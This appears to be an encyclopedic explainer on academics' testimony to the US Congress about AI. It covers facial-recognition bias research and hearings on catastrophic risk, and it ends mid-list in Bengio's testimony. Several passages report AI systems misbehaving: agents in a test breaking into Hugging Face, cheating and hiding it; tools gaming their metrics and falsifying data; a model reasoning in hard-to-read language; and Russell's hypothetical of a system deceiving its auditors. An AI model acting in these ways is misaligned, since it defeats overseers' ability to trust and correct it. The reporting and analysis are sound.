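# Academic witnesses on AI before the US Congress: present harms and catastrophic risk

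## Who are the two groups of witnesses, and how does a hearing work?

Since 2019, university researchers have testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before committees of the US House of Representatives and Senate. They have warned about harm that AI systems already do, such as facial recognition software misidentifying people. They have also warned about catastrophe, in which AI kills large numbers of people or escapes human control, and in the worst case causes human extinction. In the early years, academic witnesses spoke almost entirely about present harms. The House Oversight Committee's hearing on 22 May 2019, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, dealt with civil rights and liberties. By July 2023, senators were also hearing computer science professors warn of catastrophe.

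### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, loss of privacy and the denial of a service without explanation. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to security footage of a shoplifter. Because a harm like this has a date and a victim, researchers can document it and, with enough cases, measure whether it falls more heavily on one group than another. The usual remedy is algorithmic accountability, which means requiring those who build or use automated systems to test them, explain them and answer for the damage they do.

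Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or irreversible damage to society because people either misuse it or lose control of it. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Existential risk covers only the outcomes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

Examples of catastrophic risk are harder to find, because the catastrophe has not happened. The closest is a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a witness told senators OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in a cybersecurity test. Some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and around 700 helped break into Hugging Face. The agents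 also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

That was a security breach, and it bears on catastrophe only by extrapolation. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) makes that extrapolation in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, warning that if far more capable systems do the same in a year or two, people may not notice until it is too late. Common Dreams reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. This figure is an expert's judgement rather than a rate calculated from past events, and a committee cannot check it the way it can check the facts of an arrest.

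The two groups also come from different academic fields. Witnesses on present harms mostly work in law, social science, or fairness and accountability research, the branch of computing that studies how automated systems treat different people. Witnesses on catastrophic risk mostly come from machine learning or from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the first tradition, which they call AI ethics, with 1,780 from the second, which they call AI safety. The ethics papers came from two conferences that both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took those papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found that ethics researchers have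 long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do, although both worry about transparency and weak governance.

"Present-harms witness" and "catastrophic-risk witness" describe what a person mainly talked about on a given day. A professor who spends that day on biased software may well think extinction is a real danger too. Some testimony fits neither label. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is on the witness list for the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), a hearing about AI agents that had got out of control. That is a catastrophic-risk subject, but his remedy came from accountability law, which belongs with present-harms testimony. He pointed out that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proof of human intent, and he urged lawmakers to consider strict liability (responsibility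 without proof of fault) where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

### Who counts as an academic

An academic witness, as the term is used from here on, holds a post at a university at the time of the testimony. That takes in four sorts of people:

- university faculty, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, both on the witness list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023);
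- emeritus professors, such as Gary Marcus of New York University;
- doctoral researchers, such as Joy Buolamwini, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when she testified in 2019;
- researchers at university centres, such as Dewey Murdick, who in 2023 led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown.

Neither a doctorate alone nor a research job at a company or independent nonprofit qualifies a witness as an academic. This rule excludes Kokotajlo, who runs a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. It also excludes two others who sat beside Ohm in September 2026, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Both organisations test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

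Several witnesses had a second role. Buolamwini also led an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, and Bengio also directed a research institute, Mila. Both count as academic witnesses because they held real university posts.

Sarah Myers West is harder to classify. She testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy and the public (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). AI Now began at New York University and later became independent, so its co-founder Meredith Whittaker counts as an academic for her 2019 testimony, while West strictly does not, though the two did similar work.

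Terence Tao, a mathematics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is clearly an academic, but it is unclear which group he belongs to. In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, Tao (2026) spoke to a House subcommittee mainly about discovery. He said that AI agents have solved many long-standing problems in mathematics, and that answers now arrive before anyone understands them. He also described a present harm, that students are weakening their own expertise by handing their assignments to AI. And he said that AI tools have gamed their performance measures and even falsified data to reach an assigned goal, which is close to what alignment researchers fear.

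### From invitation to printed record

Witnesses testify by invitation. According to the non-partisan Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), members of the two parties usually work out the list together, informally. People in Congress still call them majority or minority witnesses, depending on which party asked for them. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, then usually sends each witness a letter stating the hearing's purpose, subject and date. Most people accept. A committee can subpoena a reluctant witness, but it often holds the hearing without them. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to come in September 2026, and the hearing went ahead.

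Next the witness submits written testimony. Senate committees other than Appropriations must receive it at least a day before the hearing, and most ask for it 24 to 72 hours before, according to a second guide in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series, on testimony. The chair and the ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, can waive the deadline. Committees seldom limit the length, so an academic can include the evidence, citations and caveats here. Staff may also use it to draft questions for the members.

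At the hearing, members make opening remarks, and then each witness gives a short oral statement, typically of five minutes. Kokotajlo's, which he published with a link to the full written version, gives a fair idea of how much fits. He offered a forecast (about a 50% chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028), three reasons why misbehaviour by AI systems will become harder to spot, and two policy recommendations. He did not have time to explain how he arrived at the 50%. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, but do so more often in investigations.

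Members then question the witnesses, and House rules guarantee every committee member five minutes with each one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, but several of its committees have set the same limit. The parties usually alternate in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. The format is awkward for a scholar because the member picks the topic and can use up the time on a speech, so short answers work well. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly read, Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", Liu reported. Hobbhahn then explained that researchers had seen a model reason in partly unintelligible language the year before.

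After the hearing, members may send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record. Witnesses reply in writing and can answer at greater length than they could at the hearing, though these exchanges get little attention.

Most Senate committees post the written statements on their websites shortly after the hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ*, and they must put a transcript or recording online within 21 business days. Most committees later publish a volume containing the transcript and often the prepared statements, answers to written questions and letters from people who did not appear. Words quoted as testimony to Congress may therefore never have been spoken at the hearing. In the printed record of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), for example, Murdick's spoken testimony begins on page 8 and his prepared statement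 on page 49.

### What a hearing can and cannot do

Congress holds hearings to gather information for legislation, oversee the executive branch, investigate wrongdoing and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. A hearing does not itself make law. Even after a hearing on legislation, the committee need not write a bill, and if it does, it need not use the testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026).

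A bill moves forward at a markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A bill can reach markup without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Subcommittees cannot send bills to the full chamber, and many of the best-known AI hearings were in subcommittees, including those with Russell and Bengio in 2023 and with Ohm in 2026. After committee, the House and the Senate must both pass the same text. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, and the president can veto the bill.

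A hearing can put facts and arguments on the public record and draw the attention of other lawmakers and the press. Members can also use it to test an idea before anyone drafts a bill. The influence of testimony is hard to trace. If a bill resembles what a professor asked for, its drafters may have taken the idea from the testimony, a private meeting or an earlier bill.

Much of the contact between academics and legislators happens outside hearings. A hearing is open to the public unless members vote to close it, but a briefing can be private, which leaves outsiders dependent on what participants choose to say later. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026) reported the plan beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a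 private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Tegmark later told a reporter that he wanted an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Cirrone (2026) in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

The AI Insight Forum of September 2023 was a larger closed event. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, planned it as a dialogue of at least six hours between experts. According to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), only Schumer and three senators he had chosen could ask questions in the morning session, and the other senators could only listen. Some advocacy groups objected to the closed format and to the large share of technology executives on the guest list.

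At a roundtable, the members may do much of the talking. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes one that a House subcommittee held in April 2026. One member worried about federal workers entering sensitive data into chatbots, and another worried about AI-made pornographic images of real people. The conversation then turned to existential concerns.

### Principal hearings with academic witnesses, 2019–2026

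Four of the hearings below belong to the "Oversight of AI" series that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) counts six hearings and 21 witnesses in that series. The other two hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

| Date | Committee | Academic witnesses | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | House Oversight Committee | Joy Buolamwini (MIT), Andrew Ferguson (University of the District of Columbia), Clare Garvie (Georgetown) | Present harms: facial recognition |
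| 26 June 2019 | House Science | Joy Buolamwini (MIT), Meredith Whittaker (New York University) | Present harms: bias and accountability |
| 12 February 2020 | House Financial Services (AI task force) | Rayid Ghani (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Kearns (Pennsylvania), Philip Thomas (Massachusetts Amherst) | Present harms: bias in financial services |
| 13 July 2021 | House Judiciary (subcommittee) | Barry Friedman (New York University), Jennifer Laurin (Texas) | Present harms: police use of facial recognition |
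| 8 March 2023 | Senate Homeland Security | Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown) | Present harms: automated decisions |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary (subcommittee) | Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) | Both: rules for AI |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee (subcommittee) | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Catastrophic risk |
| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary (subcommittee) | Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | Present harms: need for binding rules |
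| 19 September 2023 | Senate Homeland Security Committee (subcommittee) | Dewey Murdick (Georgetown) | Threats to national security |
| 8 November 2023 | Senate Homeland Security | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Shannon Vallor (Edinburgh) | Present harms: work and ethics |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary (subcommittee) | David Evan Harris (Berkeley), Helen Toner (Georgetown) | Both: oversight of AI companies |
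| 18 November 2025 | House Energy and Commerce (subcommittee) | Jennifer King (Stanford), John Torous (Harvard) | Present harms: chatbots |
| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking | Sarah Myers West (AI Now Institute; doubtful case) | Economic and public risks of the AI industry |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security Committee (subcommittee) | Paul Ohm (Georgetown) | Loss of control; liability |
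| 1 December 2026 | House Science (subcommittee) | Terence Tao (UCLA) | AI in scientific discovery |

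## What did academics tell Congress about facial recognition and algorithmic bias from 2019 to 2022?

In 2019 academics told Congress that facial recognition software made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin, and that police were using it with almost no legal limits. The best-known witness was Joy Buolamwini, who appeared before two House committees five weeks apart. Legal researchers who testified alongside her at the first hearing warned that even software that recognised everyone correctly would let the government follow anyone.

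### Buolamwini's case for a moratorium

Buolamwini (2019) argued in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, prepared for the House Oversight hearing of 22 May 2019, that facial recognition was spreading with little oversight and threatened civil liberties, especially those of people who already faced discrimination. She said that its failures did real damage in policing, housing, employment and public services, and that developers trained and tested it on unrepresentative sets of faces, often collected without consent. She concluded that Congress should halt police use until it had put rules in place.

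She supported the third claim with cases. A Brown University student received death threats after facial recognition software wrongly identified her as a suspect in the Sri Lanka Easter bombings. New Zealand's online passport checker rejected an Asian man's photograph because it registered his eyes as closed. In Brooklyn, 134 tenants were fighting their landlord's plan to install a face-recognition entry system. She also cited Ousmane Bah, a Black teenager who blamed the technology for his being mistaken for a thief in Apple stores. He had filed his lawsuit only a month earlier, and no court had tested the allegation.

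Beyond police use, she wanted companies to get opt-in consent before using face analysis in consumer products, and to let outside researchers test their software for bias. She wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition, to publish the make-up of its test photographs and report accuracy for combinations of sex and skin type. She also asked Congress to protect researchers who probe commercial systems, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, arguably made some of their methods a crime.

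Her written and spoken testimony gave different end points for the moratorium. In writing, she proposed that it last until regulations were in force. When Chairman Elijah Cummings asked her at the hearing how long it should last, she said until scientific evidence showed that the technology was mature, according to the printed record, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). A company could make its technology mature by improving its product, but only Congress could supply the regulations.

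### What *Gender Shades* measured

Buolamwini's interest began when face-tracking software at MIT failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. She then examined the photographs that researchers used to measure progress in the field. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that people with lighter skin made up 86.2% of one standard test set and 79.6% of another, which NIST had released. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the NIST set, so a program could fail on most of them and still get a high overall score.

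Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type for each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

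In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which labelled each face male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that received the wrong label.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
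| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Breaking down the results by sex alone or skin tone alone would have hidden how badly the products did on these women.

Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. The gap remained. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This result does not establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair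 that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not disclosed.

In her testimony Buolamwini also cited a finer breakdown by individual skin type, in which the error rate for some groups of darker-skinned women reached 47%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. (Her statement printed the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men as 0.08%, a slip for 0.8%.)

The study came up in the hearing's most quoted exchange. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini whether the algorithms worked best on women, on people of colour or on people of different gender expressions. Buolamwini said no each time. She said they worked best on white men and that the people who designed them were "definitely white men". When Ocasio-Cortez asked whether this could worsen inequality in criminal justice, Buolamwini said it already was.

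The exchange made a statistical finding easy to grasp but less precise. *Gender Shades* recorded skin type rather than race. Face++, a Chinese product, does not fit the remark about designers, and it did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. The last answer also went beyond the study, because Buolamwini and Gebru had tested software that classifies people by sex, while police use software to identify people.

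### The companies' objections and the second audit

According to Buolamwini, IBM and Microsoft researchers who could not accept the licence on her photographs assembled comparable ones and reproduced the study's findings. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products of the three companies named in the study. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

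Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's product mislabelled 22.50%, error rates similar to those of the original three companies in 2017. This suggests that publicity pushed the companies in the first audit to act, though they may have been planning new versions anyway.

In a second statement, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told the House Science Committee that two Amazon executives, Matthew Wood and Michael Punke, had tried to discredit the research with false claims. One was that she had not made her method available. She replied that it had been public since her 2017 master's thesis and that the photographs were free for non-commercial use. More than 70 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit in an open letter. Four years later,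 Bengio warned the Senate about catastrophic risk.

Amazon's better objection was that guessing someone's sex and matching a face to a name are separate tasks. That is true, and Buolamwini and Gebru had called for further work on identification. Buolamwini told Congress in response that matching is harder. A program that guesses sex chooses between two labels, whereas a police search may compare one face with millions.

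### From guessing sex to matching faces

Some evidence about matching already existed. Buolamwini cited a 2012 study, co-written by a former FBI facial recognition expert, in which systems did worse on women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. In a government-backed test of 11 commercial systems, published in February 2019, the systems were slower and less accurate for darker-skinned people.

Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described the group's test of Rekognition. The ACLU compared photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots and got 28 false matches, three of them with members of the committee she was addressing. 40% of the false matches involved people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for police work. The threshold is the similarity score at which the software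 reports a match, so lowering it produces more matches, including more wrong ones. Amazon's objection was a fair criticism of the test, but no federal law required police to use the recommended setting.

Buolamwini told the committee that police in South Wales had reported a false-positive rate of 91%. That is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of scanned faces that were misidentified, and it can be high even when the software rarely errs. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are on a watch list. If the software spots all 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it produces about 110 alerts, and about 100 of them, or 91%, are for people who are not on the list. The 91% figure is therefore a good reason to distrust an individual alert.

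The most thorough evidence came in December 2019, seven months after Buolamwini's first appearance. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. They distinguished false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, from false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people. In a police search, false positives are the dangerous errors because they can lead officers to the wrong person.

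When the algorithms compared two photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. When they searched a whole database, false-positive rates were highest for Black women. But some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate database-search algorithms showed hardly any differences between groups. The NIST results confirmed that unequal error rates were widespread in face matching and showed that developers could largely avoid them. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the results did not settle the argument over it.

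Accuracy has since improved. The best algorithms in NIST's continuing tests find the right person in well over 99% of searches when the photographs are good. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that differences between groups had shrunk. Even the best Western-designed systems still produced more false positives for some groups when comparing two photographs, though the rates were very low in absolute terms. Buolamwini's 2019 figures no longer describe leading products. They are also a poor guide to police searches, where the photograph may be a blurred still from a shop camera.

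### Why better accuracy answers only one of the arguments

Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, told the May 2019 panel that he was worried about the case where facial recognition works "100 percent of the time". Clare Garvie, of Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, pointed to China as an example. She said that if everyone were enrolled in the database and there were enough cameras on the street, officials could upload a person's photograph and see where they had been over a two-week period, including at a rally or an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. Chicago and Detroit had bought software capable of such real-time tracking, though Chicago said it did not use it.

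The argument about unequal failure is roughly that the software misidentifies some groups more often, so those groups unfairly face more false accusations. It would no longer apply if developers removed the difference. The argument about liberty is that the state should not be able to identify and follow people who are not suspected of anything. Fixing the errors would not answer that objection, and it would make the tracking more dependable.

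Buolamwini held both views. When Rep. Peter Welch asked whether she would still require consent if the racial bias disappeared, she said yes. She gave the example, reported by The Intercept, of IBM equipping New York police to search video for people by skin tone and facial hair, which would be a better tool for racial profiling if it worked perfectly.

Andrew Ferguson, then a law professor at the University of the District of Columbia, based his testimony almost entirely on liberty. He said the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, "will not save us", because courts rule case by case and years late. Guliani noted that the Supreme Court's leading decision on mobile-phone tracking, *Carpenter v. United States*, came two decades after people began carrying the phones. Ferguson proposed that Congress ban face surveillance, the scanning of people without individual suspicion,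 for ordinary police work. Police could still search for a particular suspect if they swore to probable cause, limited the collection of other people's faces and recorded what they did. He modelled these conditions on wiretap law.

Garvie said that police were submitting bad pictures to the software, a problem that neither a better algorithm nor a warrant would solve. New York officers looking for a beer thief had submitted a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought the suspect resembled, and police in at least six jurisdictions had submitted artists' sketches. In one Washington County case, officers charged a man whom the software had matched with 70% confidence, although it had matched another man with 90% confidence. Garvie also said that police in New York had made close to 3,000 arrests with the help of facial recognition and had not told the vast majority of those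 arrested that they had used it.

She also pointed out that equal error rates would not mean equal treatment. She said San Diego police had run facial recognition searches on African Americans at up to 2.5 times the rate for other people, and mugshot databases contain a disproportionate number of Black people. A group that police search more often will suffer more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

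### How police and industry replied

Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives with 40 years in policing, spoke for the police at the May 2019 hearing. He conceded most of the academics' facts and cited the *Gender Shades* figures himself. He said departments were buying software they did not understand, with little training and no agreed practice, and were blamed when it went wrong. But he thought San Francisco's new ban on city use was an understandable overreaction, and he doubted that a moratorium was wise while the country still faced threats. He wanted training, published policies and a technical standard, and said software that could not meet the standard had no place in society.

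The witnesses disagreed mostly about what should happen while Congress wrote the rules. Alexander would have let police keep using facial recognition under interim limits, while Buolamwini, Garvie and Guliani would have stopped them. Ferguson agreed that Congress should pause its use if it was not going to regulate it. Cummings sided with the academics on this point, calling the technology "defective", and the committee's senior Republican, Jim Jordan, wanted a "time out". Congress has not passed a moratorium.

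Two weeks later Kimberly Del Greco, an FBI official, told the same committee that the bureau treated a match as an investigative lead and never as a positive identification. Garvie had already testified that some local officers skipped this safeguard and went straight from a match to an arrest.

No company that sold the technology sat on the May panel. In January 2020, Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, presented the industry's case, arguing for rules instead of bans. They could draw on the new NIST results, in which the best algorithms performed well across groups. Meredith Whittaker of New York University's AI Now Institute, on the same panel, wanted governments and companies to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings whether or not it was accurate. Her objection applied even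 to the best products, so the NIST results could not settle the disagreement.

The academics' evidence in 2019 had a large gap on wrongful arrests. When Rep. Carol Miller asked about those caused by the software, Guliani said that nobody had full data, because police did not publish error rates and often did not tell defendants. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 was a clear example of the problem Garvie had described in general terms. Williams told his story in July 2021 to a House Judiciary subcommittee, which also heard from two law professors. Barry Friedman of New York University, who founded a project on rules for policing, favoured regulation by statute. Jennifer Laurin of the University of Texas was an expert in criminal procedure and forensic evidence.

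### Bias beyond facial recognition

At a broader House Science Committee hearing on 26 June 2019, Buolamwini again described her research on faces, but most of her statement concerned automated decisions about jobs, welfare, medicine and immigration. She said such systems can harm people by making more errors on one group, or by imposing an "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort people spend trying to fit a system designed for somebody else. Her example was a transgender Uber driver whom the company's software prompted to verify their identity more than 100 times in 18 months. The driver had to pull over and lose working time for each check, and Uber eventually suspended them over inconsistent photographs.

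Her other evidence varied in strength. Amazon had built a recruitment tool, trained on ten years of past hiring, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". This was an observed failure, though in an internal tool. For self-driving cars, she cited a laboratory test in which the 24 best pedestrian-detection methods missed children more often than adults. The test raised the concern that cars would hit more children but did not show that they would. A well-known program for spotting melanoma had been tested almost entirely on light skin, so nobody knew how well it worked on dark skin.

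Buolamwini's most unusual request was an "AI accountability tax" of 0.5% on the revenue of six large technology companies. She calculated that it would raise $4.4 billion a year for independent research and for people whom AI had harmed. She wanted the tax partly because of her own experience with Amazon, which had attacked her work and was now co-funding a government research programme on fairness in AI. She said this made her less inclined to apply for the programme's funding.

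Whittaker, at the same hearing, laid more stress on who controls the technology. In the printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she lists familiar failures, such as voice recognition that hears men better than women. She then says that "100 percent accurate AI" used to monitor vulnerable people would still raise questions of power and freedom. A few companies owned most of the systems, and trade secrecy kept outsiders from testing them. She asked Congress for four things:

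- assessments of an algorithm's likely effects before a public body or company acquires or uses it;
- a duty on technology companies to waive trade secrecy where it blocks oversight;
- public disclosure of AI systems that help make decisions about consumers;
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors in the industry.

Jack Clark of OpenAI, the industry witness that day, largely agreed. He said engineers were deploying systems that were "good enough", and that Congress should ask who they were good enough for. He expected the technical faults to be easier to resolve than the social questions of who uses a system and on whom. He proposed more government testing through NIST and more money for research that brings lawyers and social scientists together with engineers. His remedies were milder than Whittaker's, and he did not join her call to make companies waive trade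 secrecy.

On 12 February 2020, the House Financial Services Committee's AI task force heard from three computer scientists about bias in lending: Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania and Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon (House Committee on Financial Services, *Perspectives on artificial intelligence*, 2020). Their testimony complicated the demand for an unbiased algorithm, because fairness has several reasonable definitions that can conflict.

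For example, a lender might use software to screen two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. In group A, 200 would default, and in group B, 100 would. In both groups, the software rejects 80% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay. In group A it rejects 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so a third of those rejected would have repaid. In group B it rejects 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, so more than half would have repaid. The error rates are identical, yet a rejection is much less reliable in group B. If the lender adjusts the software to make rejections equally reliable, the error rates will differ. The software cannot satisfy both definitions unless the groups default at the same rate or it makes no mistakes.

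Leaving race out of the data does not avoid the need to choose a definition of fairness, because other information can stand in for race. Buolamwini had given the House Science Committee the example of postal codes, which in the United States follow old lines of segregation. Kearns argued that regulators should look at what a model does as well as the data that goes into it. Thomas's research offered a way to build software that meets a chosen definition of fairness with high probability, but somebody still has to choose the definition. Ghani wanted lawmakers to judge the whole decision process, including the people who act on the software's output.

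## What did academics tell Congress about loss of control and extinction?

On 25 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, two computer science professors, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that people could lose control of AI and that this might lead to human extinction. They testified under oath alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Two months earlier, all three had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

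Amodei spent most of his opening statement on a nearer-term danger, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied this risk for six months. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he said that current models could supply some of the expertise such a person lacked, though unreliably, and that models two or three years later might supply all of it. Russell and Bengio also worried about weapons, but they argued that an AI system could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, too.

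### Russell on wrong goals

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, started from a definition that AI researchers had borrowed from philosophy and economics, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination on a map, and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell called the danger that people specify the wrong objective the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

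Greater capability makes a wrong objective more dangerous. Suppose a company tells an AI system to raise its reported profits. A weak system suggests price changes. A more capable one may find that falsifying the accounts works better, and a very capable one may also realize that the auditors could stop it and that it would help to mislead them. Russell said that more intelligent systems could pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to pursue the objective they had been given. None of this requires consciousness. He compared it to losing at chess to a program that plays better.

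His real-world example had weaker support than the argument. He told senators that social media algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. In writing, he said only that theoretical analysis and simulations suggested this. Researchers could not check it with large experiments because the companies would not share their data.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, posed a further problem because nobody chose their objectives. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write to get things, such as votes, money or a spouse. Russell reasoned that a model that imitates the writing might also pick up the goals. He pointed to "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept telling a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The episode fits Russell's hypothesis,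 but a model with no such goal might produce the same text by following the pattern of a love story. Russell acknowledged that researchers could not read a model's goals from its internal workings.

He summed up his research in a question: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" By power he meant something like the ability to decide what happens. "Forever" makes the problem hard, because a safeguard that usually works will eventually fail if the system keeps running. He told the senators that nuclear regulators had once accepted designs with one major core accident every 10,000 years and now expected one every 10 million. Engineers could meet that standard because they understood reactors, but he thought the understanding of AI was in its infancy.

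People also cannot count on outwitting a system more capable than they are. Russell therefore preferred designs with a mathematical guarantee of safety. One approach he favoured has the machine learn what people want instead of pursuing an objective fixed in advance. He acknowledged that this work was far from ready for use.

### Bengio on three routes to catastrophe

Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the subcommittee that he used to think human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, would take between a few decades and a century. He now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades.

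He was swayed by how much more capable a familiar method had become when companies gave it far more data and computing power. He thought that current systems had largely mastered intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning, which researchers might be close to supplying. He also expected AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it, because programs can copy themselves, learn from many sources at once and run indefinitely. He worried most that human-level AI might arrive within five years, because governments and scientists would probably need longer than that to prepare.

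Bengio compared the control problem to a contract. A company that hires a supplier cannot write down every circumstance that might arise, so the supplier can keep to the letter of the contract and still defeat its purpose. A goal given to an AI system has similar gaps. A supplier may also understand what the company meant and exploit a loophole anyway, so the common reassurance that a really intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant is not enough.

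He described three routes to major harm:

- **Deliberate misuse.** Someone instructs a capable system to design a pathogen or a computer virus. AI makes this easier for people without expertise.
- **Accidents with AI used as a tool.** Bengio put biased loan software here, along with military officers who trust a faulty recommendation during a nuclear alert.
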